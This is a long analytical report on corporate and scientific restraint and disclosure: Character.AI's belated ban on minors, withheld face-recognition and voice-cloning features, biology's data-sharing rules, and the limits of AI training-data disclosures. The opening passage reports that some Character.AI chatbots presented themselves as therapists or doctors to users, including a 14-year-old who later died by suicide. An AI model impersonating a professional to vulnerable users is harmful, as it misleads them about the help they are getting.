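Character.AI gave young people access to its main feature and restricted it only after harm had occurred. The service lets users hold long, open-ended conversations with AI characters, some of which presented themselves as therapists or doctors. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida who had become attached to one of the characters, died by suicide.

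His mother sued that October. Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* describes the claim that Character.AI and Google had put an untested product on the market knowing it probably posed serious risks. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her lawsuit and those of other families, so no trial established whether the chatbot had caused the death.

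Character.AI banned minors from its chatbots on November 25, 2025, according to Ta Nea's *Character.AI* (2026). That was 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother's lawsuit. The company took a long time to decide on a change it could have made quickly. The order of events suggests that legal pressure contributed, though it doesn't show how much.

The ban also left a large store of old conversations. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that 42 attorneys general objected. Among other things, they feared that a new owner could bypass or drop the limits on minors. Clubic's *Si un chatbot fait faillite, que deviennent vos données ?* says these limits were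 described as voluntary and incomplete.

In December, Character.AI announced a sale for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Excluding them addresses much of the worry about children's data, but does not by itself require the buyer to keep new minors away from the chatbots.

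### Judging whether restraint will last

A company that explains why it is holding back a feature, but not under what conditions it would release it, can release it later without breaking a promise. Google's 2011 explanation and Meta's more recent promise of a "thoughtful approach" both leave that option open. OpenAI was more specific about Voice Engine, saying in 2024 that any broad release of voice cloning should include a check that the speaker was knowingly taking part and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

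Outsiders can compare those conditions with the current product. OpenAI's documentation describes the consent check but mentions no such list. Access is still restricted, so the company has not contradicted what it said. However, it did not promise to release the feature once both safeguards were ready, or set a date for deciding.

Holding back a feature is also less likely to keep it off the market when a newcomer can build it from public material and has less to lose. Clearview had no social network whose members might leave in protest. Meta had much more to lose, and in 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims over its use of biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*.

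Holding back a feature can be worthwhile for a large company even when a newcomer already offers something similar, because the number of users matters. Meta correctly pointed out in February 2026 that some products like Name Tag already existed. In 2024, two Harvard students had combined Meta's smart glasses with PimEyes, a face-search service, to identify strangers on the Boston subway, but they had to connect the two themselves. Meta's manufacturing partner sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, and a built-in feature could make identifying people on the street routine. An assessor should therefore ask how many people would use the large company's version, as well as whether a substitute exists.

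Young people can ask other chatbots to play a character, so Character.AI's ban may have moved some companion chats elsewhere without ending them.

Laws can keep restraint in place after a company changes owner or strategy, but so far they cover only parts of these norms. Mondaq's *Is This Real?* reports that US states are increasingly imposing liability for some AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. The scope of these laws is still uncertain. In November 2026 Elvis Presley's rights holders sued the music generator Suno under Tennessee's law, and Fox Rothschild's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) calls it an open question whether that law covers general-purpose tools.

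The law on face search is also unsettled. The US has no comprehensive federal law on biometric privacy. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview is challenging a British fine, arguing that its technology does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business. In July 2026, a US appeals court threw out the company's settlement of privacy claims (Wood, 2026, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*). A rule that could shut Clearview down would matter much more than a fine it could treat as a business expense.

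### Cases nobody hears about

These cases became known because a company disclosed its restraint or because the restraint failed. OpenAI announced it was holding back Voice Engine. Reporters learned about the watermark and Name Tag from internal documents, and Clearview attracted attention by selling what larger companies had refused to sell. There may be no public trace when a company and its rivals all quietly reject a feature, or when a company considers holding a feature back but releases it anyway.

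The cases therefore can't show how often restraint holds, and it isn't clear whether they make it look stronger or weaker than it is. If many successes went unreported, companies hold back more reliably than these examples suggest. But companies also have good reason to publicize restraint when they lose little by it, and to keep quiet about warnings they ignored. An auditor with access to a company's internal product reviews could get a better estimate by listing every feature that reviewers advised against in a given year, then checking which ones the company has since released.

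## Writing and enforcing a rule for sharing scientific data

A promise to share scientific data is easier to check than a company's promise about a feature it never released, because outsiders can see whether the dataset is in a public archive. Biologists have spent decades writing rules that take advantage of this. These rules, known as data-sharing protocols, state which data researchers must share, when, with whom and on what terms.

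Anyone who writes a protocol has to answer six questions. The table gives the answers for three systems: the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003; the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures; and GISAID, a database of virus genomes that health agencies use to track outbreaks.

| Question | Human Genome Project, from 1996 | Protein Data Bank | GISAID |
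|---|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Stretches of human DNA sequence over 1,000 bases (DNA letters) long | The positions of a protein's atoms and the measurements behind them | Virus genomes, with the date and place of collection |
| By when? | Preferably within a day | When the paper comes out | No fixed deadline |
| Where? | The laboratory's website, then public databases once finished | The PDB | GISAID's own database |
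| On what terms? | No restrictions on use | No restrictions on use | Users give their names and may not pass the data on |
| With what credit? | At first, whatever users chose to give | A published paper and a citable code for each structure | Users must acknowledge the laboratories and try to collaborate with them |
| With what penalty? | Loss of a grant or of a place in the project | The journal refuses the paper | Loss of access |

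### Daily release of human DNA

In 1992 the two US government funders of the Human Genome Project, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, gave laboratories six months to put their data in public databases. The biologists John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm, already shared their data sooner than that. Sharing unfinished results helped their laboratories catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily release to this worm project. Sulston and Waterston proposed daily release for human DNA data in February 1996, at a meeting of about 50 scientists and administrators in Bermuda.

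Under the resulting Bermuda Principles, laboratories would automatically release every assembly (a stretch of sequence pieced together from shorter fragments) longer than 1,000 bases, preferably within a day, and would submit finished sequence to the public databases immediately. All of this sequence would be in the public domain. Scientists thought 1,000 bases was the shortest length likely to be accurate, and the participants raised the threshold to 2,000 a year later.

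Daily release let laboratories coordinate their work and stopped the largest ones from exploiting data that no one else had seen. It also made patents on raw sequence harder to get, since an inventor cannot patent what is already public. But Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist who boycotted the meeting, objected that a laboratory needs more than 24 hours to check that its machines are working. Craig Venter, who later led the rival company Celera, warned against relying on data that nobody had reviewed. Sulston replied that the release was only preliminary and that people could ignore it if they preferred to wait for the finished version.

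The Bermuda meeting had no power to enforce its rule, but NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, did because together they paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. In 1996, both made rapid release a condition of their grants. Laboratories also had to list on a public index the regions of DNA they planned to sequence. From 1997, a laboratory could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before, so withholding data reduced how much new DNA it could claim. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's genome institute, described the resulting peer pressure as "punishment by public humiliation".

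Germany was the hardest test of the rule. Its research ministry let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of drug companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 the heads of the two US genome programs warned the ministry that a country with such a policy was, in effect, not taking part in the project. A leading German scientist, André Rosenthal, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks (about $12 million) unless he could publish his data immediately. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had dropped the restriction for its sequencing laboratories, but it kept the restriction until 2004 for the other laboratories in its genome program.

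The ministry later explained that it had changed its policy mainly to keep German scientists as equal members of the international project. The change went against the ministry's own commercial plans, so the norm was binding in this case. But the ministry may have given up little, because it could not trace any patents to the companies' privileged access.

Nearly all laboratories released data rapidly and before publication, but only a few released it daily. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some centers were releasing data as rarely as every three months in 1997 because of technical problems. In Japan, finished sequence could still take up to six months to become public in 1998. The daily deadline was still useful because it gave the funders a clear standard to hold slower laboratories to.

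### Protecting the people who release early

A scientist who releases data before writing a paper may see somebody else publish the discovery first, which scientists call being scooped. In January 2003 about 40 scientists, database managers and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to deal with this problem. The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) sets out what they agreed. It covers "community resource projects", which exist mainly to produce data for other researchers, and it divides the work of keeping the system going among three groups:

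- Funders require free release as a condition of the grant, make sure it happens, and pay for the databases and for the producers' own first analysis.
- Producers publish a description of their plans at the start, then release good data immediately and without restrictions.
- Users cite the source and respect the producers' wish to publish the first major analysis.

The users' duty was only a matter of etiquette. The participants considered guaranteeing producers the right to publish first, but concluded that the necessary restrictions would defeat the purpose of open release. They asked producers to accept occasional bad behavior in exchange for a much larger benefit, and asked journals and reviewers to help keep the system fair.

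A workshop in Toronto in May 2009 made these norms more precise. Under its statement, data producers should publish a "marker paper" that describes the dataset and the analyses they intend to do. They may ask others to hold off on publishing these analyses, but only those that cover the whole dataset, and ideally for no more than a year. Anyone may publish on other questions at any time if they cite the source. Users whose plans overlap with the producers' should talk to them about publishing together.

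The Toronto statement also extended early release to more kinds of data, such as protein measurements and large clinical collections. It exempted projects designed to test a particular hypothesis, which can wait to release their data until they publish. This limit is sensible because such a project's data may be useful to few people besides its competitors.

Several projects put these ideas into practice. The scientists sequencing the pig genome set out their plans in a marker paper, *Pig genome sequence*. *‘Pop-Up’ Governance* reports that UK10K, a British sequencing project, set a one-year moratorium on outsiders' publications and had a committee oversee it. Such a moratorium delays some papers but not access to the data, so other researchers can start work at once.

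People at the Toronto workshop reported that outsiders' papers had rarely harmed the producers' own later publications. But many of these participants came from large, well-known projects, and a small laboratory with one dataset and one doctoral student to analyze it has more to lose.

### Controlled access to human genomes

Public release suits a reference genome, but it is dangerous for patients whose DNA is linked to their medical records. A person cannot change their genome after a leak, and their genome also reveals information about their relatives. Removing names is not enough to protect patients. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could work out from a study's pooled statistics whether that person had taken part. NIH responded by taking such statistics off its public website.

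Archives therefore release most individual genomes as controlled-access data, which only approved applicants can use for stated purposes. An applicant to NIH describes the project, names the people who will see the data, and promises not to share the data with anyone else and to destroy it when the project ends. The biosecurity data levels would apply a similar method to data on dangerous viruses.

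Generative AI makes that promise harder to keep because a model can memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) therefore treats a model trained on controlled-access genomes, including its weights, as a copy of the data. Approved researchers may train a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They must delete the model when the project closes, although they can ask to renew the project. They may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

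NIH presented these limits as temporary until it issues fuller guidance. They protect patients but prevent outside scientists from testing a published result on the model that produced it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) has asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments, where other approved researchers could run the same model without taking a copy. This seems better than a general right to share, because nobody can recall a shared model that turns out to leak patient data.

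NIH (2025) has also proposed a broader policy and took comments on it until March 2026. All researchers it funds would have to control access to certain data, including genomes, measurements of a person's proteins and facial images. They could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and a review had found very little risk, or if a law or treaty called for it. An archive would have to check each applicant's identity and review each request in advance; requiring users to register would not be enough.

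The proposal would require researchers running studies of 100 people or more to make genomic data available to approved users within six months of generating the data. US funders set the same deadline in 1992, before the Bermuda meeting. The extra time is reasonable because private data take longer to prepare, but it shows how much slower sharing becomes when a protocol must also protect people.

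Rules against misusing controlled data are also harder to enforce than rules requiring deposit, because anybody can see whether a laboratory has deposited its data, but misuse happens on the user's own computer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH actively monitor whether researchers follow its security rules. FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026) reports that another federal audit found significant security gaps at All of Us, an NIH program that collects Americans' genomes and health records. The auditors wanted technical barriers to stop users from downloading individual participants' data, and NIH agreed.

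All of Us is also a good example of what controlled access makes possible. By July 2026, it held data on 747,000 people and 535,000 genomes (Stanciuc 2026, *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database*). Researchers use the data for free and have published more than 1,400 papers with it (Mondaq, *NIH’s “All Of Us” Milestone*). Probably few of the participants would have agreed to put their medical records on a public website.

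### Deposit as a condition of publication

Deposits were voluntary when the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and many scientists published pictures of a protein without depositing the positions of its atoms. Around 1990, after crystallographers had campaigned for a firmer rule, journals began to require a deposit before publication. The archive gives each structure a short code, which authors print in the paper, so an editor can confirm the deposit in a minute without knowing anything about the protein.

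The early rule let authors keep a deposited structure hidden for a year after their paper appeared. Structural biologists like to delay release as long as possible to keep an advantage over competitors, as Hill and Stein (2025) explain in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. A 1998 policy change ended the one-year delay by tying release to publication. The archive has since grown to more than 200,000 structures, which scientists have used to design drugs and to train AI systems such as AlphaFold 3.

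The rule works for university scientists because they need to publish papers to get jobs and grants. Like a conference's rules, it doesn't affect companies that don't want to publish. Drug companies, for example, hold many structures that they have never tried to publish.

### Credit as a condition of access

GISAID came out of a dispute over who benefits from shared data. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to the World Health Organization, objecting that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesia could not afford. GISAID opened its database the following year with terms meant to reassure countries with similar concerns. Under these terms, laboratories keep their rights in the sequences they submit, and users have to identify themselves, credit the laboratories and try to work with them.

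Laboratories around the world sent GISAID more than 15 million coronavirus genomes in the first few years of the COVID-19 pandemic. This is good evidence that scientists will share quickly on these terms, but the emergency also gave them a strong reason to share, so we can't tell how many would have done so without the terms. Other scientists found the terms too restrictive because users of GISAID cannot republish its data alongside their analysis. In 2021, hundreds signed a letter asking laboratories to post their sequences in fully open databases as well.

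GISAID also decides for itself when somebody has broken its terms. In March 2023 it suspended a group of scientists who had analyzed genetic data from a market in Wuhan linked to early COVID-19 cases. Chinese researchers had posted the data, and GISAID accused the group of trying to publish ahead of them. The group said it had offered to collaborate. GISAID soon restored the group's access, but the episode shows why a rule that cuts off access to data people need in an emergency should let the accused appeal to someone independent.

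### Promises to share on request

Many journals let authors keep their data and just promise to share it on request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) tested such promises in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They requested data from 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. Only 14% of these authors replied, and about 7% supplied the data.

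Psychologists did somewhat better in an earlier test. Wicherts and colleagues (2006), in *The poor availability of psychological research data for reanalysis*, asked for the data behind 141 articles in journals of the American Psychological Association. The articles' authors had signed an agreement to share their data, but after six months the researchers had received only about a quarter of the 249 datasets. Some authors may have been too busy to answer or may have distrusted a stranger's motives.

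Requests for data also become less useful with time. Vines and colleagues (2014) requested data from 516 biology papers that were 2 to 22 years old for *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*. The odds that a dataset still existed fell by 17% a year, which would leave them at about 16% of their starting level after ten years. Authors change jobs, lose old email addresses and throw away computers, so even those who sincerely promised to share their data may become unable to.

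A firmer journal rule can help, depending on what it requires. In 2011, *Science* began requiring authors to provide their data and code to anyone who asked. For *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) requested both for 204 papers published under that rule and got them for 44%. This is much better than 7%, though the papers came from different fields and the requests differed.

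The best comparison of journals with different rules in a single field is *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* (2013). Vines and colleagues searched for the data behind papers that had all used the same method of analyzing genetic populations. Some journals had no data policy, some recommended that authors archive their data, and others required it. Recommending archiving was hardly more effective than having no policy. When journals required both archiving and a statement in the paper of where the data were, the odds of finding the data online were almost 1,000 times higher than with no policy.

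A thousandfold increase in the odds means a much smaller increase in the share of papers with data online. If that share were 1% without a policy, it would rise to about 91%. The size of the increase in odds is also uncertain, because few papers at journals without a policy had any data online. Authors who dislike sharing may have avoided the strict journals, which would make the rules look more effective than they were. But the choice of journal alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, especially since merely recommending sharing had so little effect.

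A legal requirement does not guarantee compliance either. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the regulator had not imposed any, even though outsiders could see which results were missing.

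### What restricted gene data cost other researchers

Celera, the company Venter led, began sequencing the human genome in 1999 in competition with the public project. It disclosed an incomplete draft in 2001. Academic scientists could use the data free for noncommercial research, but nobody could redistribute them, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a license. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003, so their lead would last two years at most.

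The restrictions created a natural experiment, an unplanned situation that resembles an experiment. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared later research on 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first with later research on other genes. The measures included scientific papers on a gene's links to diseases and other traits, and whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on it.

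Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each between 2001 and 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% were in use in a diagnostic test by 2009, compared with 5.4% of the others. But this comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project deliberately started with genes already known to matter in medicine, so Celera's genes may simply have been less interesting.

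Williams dealt with this problem in three ways:

1. The first test adjusted for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001, and for where the gene was located. The gap shrank but did not disappear.
2. Another test compared each gene with itself before and after it became public. Celera's restrictions went with 0.11 fewer papers per gene each year, about 45% of the average. They also lowered the chance that scientists had found at least tentative evidence linking the gene to a trait by 8.3 percentage points.
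3. The last test used only Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier research did not predict which genes would have to wait the extra year, so the two groups were a fair match.

In the last test, genes restricted for longer soon drew as many new papers per year as those released earlier, but knowledge about them lagged for the rest of the study. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each year of restriction and never making it up. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

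These figures don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 after the company was founded, possibly because of the competition. If so, Celera could have sped up research on all genes while slowing research on its own genes. Celera was also applying for patents, and some scientists may have avoided its genes because they feared a future patent more than the license. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have kept the benefit of Celera's work without slowing research on its genes. For example, a public body could have bought the company's rights and released the data.

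A rule that lets producers keep data private for a year may do harm that lasts longer than the year. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most and allowed academic research, yet the loss persisted after they ended. The Toronto approach, which lets everyone use the data but reserves certain papers for the producers, should do less harm, although no comparable study has measured its effects.

### Races to solve protein structures

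Competition can also lower the quality of what scientists share. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist deciding how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but increases the risk that a rival will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush those projects the most.

The Protein Data Bank is useful for testing this prediction because it records objective measures of how well each structure fits the evidence. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific potential from what was known about it beforehand. Structures with more potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This makes it more likely that competition caused the rush, since a protein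 that is hard to study should cause trouble for both groups.

Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The estimate covers one field with unusually good records, and it measures the effect of racing for credit, which the rule on deposits did not cause. The deposits at least let other scientists find out which structures to redo.

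The Human Genome Project avoided much of this problem by having laboratories claim separate regions of DNA in advance. They still competed for funding and prestige, but they had less reason to race to the same sequence. A protocol can copy this arrangement when scientists share a goal, but doing so is much harder when each laboratory chooses its own target and keeps the choice secret.

Losing a race to publish first sets scientists back, but less than they might fear. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they were 20% less likely to get into a leading journal. The study could follow only teams that had deposited a structure, so it leaves out any that gave up earlier. It also covers teams that worked separately, and doesn't measure how often scientists lose a race because they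 shared their data. Still, it suggests that modest protection for data producers, such as reserving the first analysis for them, may be enough to make early release acceptable.

### Why some of these rules held

The rules that researchers followed were all backed by organizations that controlled something researchers wanted. NIH and the Wellcome Trust controlled grants and places in a famous project, and journals controlled publication. The psychologists who failed to send their data had signed an agreement to share them, but their papers had already been published. A funder or journal therefore has the most leverage before it gives the reward, when it can withhold the last payment or the final acceptance until the data are in the archive.

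The person with that leverage also has to be able to spot a breach easily. A busy administrator could check compliance by looking for a structure's code or a laboratory's entry on a public index. "Available on request" can't be checked until somebody asks, and by then the journal's editors have usually lost interest. The clinical trials register shows that visibility isn't enough to ensure compliance, but it did let DeVito and colleagues name the sponsors who had not complied, which would have been hard if the promises had been private.

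The evidence that credit encourages sharing is weaker. The Human Genome Project's few, well-funded producers released data rapidly before the Fort Lauderdale agreement. Credit probably matters more when a protocol depends on people whom no funder or journal can compel to share. Indonesia's health ministry, for example, did not need an NIH grant, but GISAID could offer it recognition and a say in later research.

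Checking that data exist does not show that they are good, because a researcher can satisfy a deposit rule with a mislabeled spreadsheet that nobody else can use. In 1997, the genome laboratories agreed to check quality by exchanging raw data and reassembling each other's sequences. They gave the same data to two laboratories in the hope that each would try to find more errors than the other. Few funders can afford this for every project, but they could check a random sample, and researchers would not know in advance whose data would be in it.

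### Who benefits from shared data

Open data are most useful to people who have the staff and computers to analyze them. A clinic in a poor country may spend years collecting samples, and a wealthy university may then publish the main discovery within weeks. Free access reduces this inequality among researchers, but it does not by itself help the people who gave the samples.

Indigenous peoples have particular reasons for concern about data sharing. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, most believing it was for diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, and the ancestry research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. Arizona State University settled the tribe's claims in 2010 for $700,000 and returned the remaining samples.

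The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles in 2019 in response to problems of this kind. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance intended the principles to complement FAIR, an earlier set of rules for making data findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data) and reusable. CARE adds the questions of who decides how data are used and who gains from that use.

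Some of the six questions would have different answers under a protocol that followed CARE. A body chosen by the community would have to approve any new use of the data, including uses nobody had foreseen when the researchers collected it. The terms might require researchers to report their results to the community first, or to share any income. In the Havasupai case, the scientists would have needed new approval before studying schizophrenia.

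Community control also has drawbacks. Approval takes time, and some members may want their data in a study that their leaders reject. The CARE principles have no penalties, so they bind researchers only where a funder, an archive or a law adopts them. All of Us draws more than 86% of its participants from groups that medical research has historically neglected. This should make its findings useful to more people, but representation alone does not give a community control over the data.

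Giving people control over their data can, however, lead to more sharing, because people who expect to lose control may never provide the data at all. The Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002, partly out of concern about how scientists would use its members' samples. A rule about deposits or deadlines could not have made available the data that this research would have produced.

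## Checking what commercial developers disclose about their data

People outside an AI company can rarely see the text it trained a model on, whereas anyone can look up a protein structure in a public archive. Outsiders usually have to rely on a training-data disclosure, which is a public account of what went into the model. This account may reveal much less than the data itself would. An auditor can ask of each statement who could discover that it was false and what a full disclosure would have included.

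### The Claude Mythos Preview passage

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long, but Anthropic describes the sources of the model's training data in two short paragraphs. It calls the data "a proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which other models generated. A separate paragraph covers the people Anthropic pays to help improve its models.

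| Subject | What Anthropic discloses | Who outside could check it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows site owners' instructions and skips password-protected pages | Site owners, from their own server records | Which sites supplied data, and how much |
| Other datasets | It used public and private ones | Nobody | Names, owners, versions and licenses |
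| Synthetic data | Other models generated some of the data | Nobody | Which models, for what purpose, and what share |
| Processing | It removed duplicates and classified the data | Nobody | What it removed, and how much |
| Paid workers | They compare answers and test safety | The workers and the platforms that hire them | Pay, location and instructions |
| Users' conversations | Nothing | Nobody | Whether it used them |
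| Amount and dates | Nothing | Nobody | Size, languages and the latest collection date |

Anthropic also says it conducts due diligence on its training data. The card doesn't define due diligence, so even an insider could not show this claim to be false. An auditor should give no credit for terms left undefined like this.

Comparing a developer's successive disclosures is an easy check. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the equivalent passage for the earlier Claude 4 models, in which Anthropic gave March 2025 as the cutoff for its web data and said it had used data from paid contractors and from users who opted in. The Mythos Preview passage has no date and doesn't mention users. This doesn't show that Anthropic stopped using user conversations, so an auditor should record their use as unknown.

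Anthropic has disclosed more when European law required it to. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source and confirms the use of some users' conversations and text from physical documents the company had acquired. These answers may not hold for Mythos Preview, which is a different model, but they show which questions the company can answer.

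### What a researcher would need

Researchers need to know about training data partly to interpret test scores. A model may do well on a public test because it saw the answers in training, a problem called contamination. Anthropic searched its training text for CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs there. It then altered 100 items to change their correct answers. Its model Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorization probably added little to its score.

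Anthropic also checked SWE-bench, a group of tests in which models repair real software, by having Claude estimate how likely a model was to have memorized each solution. Dropping the most suspicious 8% to 15% of problems narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. Outsiders with access to the model could write their own altered questions, but they would need the training data to repeat the search. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

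To reproduce Mythos Preview, a researcher would need the data or exact instructions for rebuilding them, the proportions of each source, and the code for processing and training. They would also need the feedback Anthropic used to shape the model's behavior, and enough computing power to repeat the training. Few outsiders could afford this even if Anthropic published everything. Checking particular statements about the data would cost much less. An auditor could search the data on Anthropic's own computers without taking a copy, much as approved scientists work with private genomes.

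*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes another substitute for full disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models would have to release a small "analog" model within three months of each launch. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original and the same training data, so that outsiders could study it instead.

The estimated cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters is $92,759, including 5,700 processor-hours to train it from scratch. This is probably far too low if the analog has to learn from all the same data as the original model. Meta reported using about 1.46 million processor-hours to train its Llama 3.1 model of that size, which would cost about $18 million at the hourly price in the estimate. An analog would also give outsiders only indirect evidence about what the original data contained.

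### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. It scores them on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, labor and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards. To earn the point for data size, for example, a company has to report the size to at least one significant figure.

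Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, and these changes raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The score fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of some others. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped reporting the computing power and energy it used for training.

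Companies did worst on data properties, which cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access, and whether anyone could replicate the dataset. They averaged 15%, and eight of the 13 scored zero. IBM earned every point, and without it the average would be about 8%. Companies averaged 31% on disclosing how they acquired their data and 25% on usage data, which here covers how much people use a model after release, where and for what, and how long the company keeps the records.

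IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues concluded that the wide range reflects companies' choices more than pressures they all face. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may care more about where a model's data came from.

The index measures disclosure, not good conduct, so a company can earn the point on working conditions by admitting that it doesn't know how its data suppliers treat their workers. The scores also don't show whether a company's answers are true.

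### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover.

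Companies have to use a form that the European Commission published in July 2025 as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts. The first identifies the company and model and gives the broad types of data. The second covers sources, including public and private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data. The third covers how the company respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. Companies must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

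Compliance was poor at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google released Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their data. By the first week of enforcement, AIAL, a research group in Dublin that includes Pandit, had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to need one but for which it has found no summary. Those models include several of IBM's newer ones, although AIAL may have overlooked some summaries because companies often put them in obscure places.

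Chinese companies have also begun to comply. In August, AIAL found a summary from only one of them, but its tracker now also lists ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The threat of fines may have contributed, and the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

The summaries are still of limited use. AIAL gives the summary for Mythos Preview a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL reported that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most companies said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so an author couldn't work out which pages the companies had copied. Anthropic's answer for Opus 5 lists kinds of sites, such as mathematics sites, and address endings such as .com and .org.

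A single grade can also hide large differences within a summary. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 90% for transparency about data processing, but 36% for public datasets and 35% for private ones. The score for the part that matters to an auditor is therefore more useful to them than the overall grade. AIAL grades what companies wrote without checking it against the data.

### California's AB 2013

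California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to the public in the state since 2022, including free ones, so it probably didn't apply to Mythos Preview while only vetted partners could use it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 subjects that a developer must cover. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether it paid for them, and whether they contain personal information or material that somebody else owns.

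AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through its unfair-competition law, which leaves much to the attorney general's discretion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all posted disclosures, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found them too vague to change how companies use data. Google, for instance, published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

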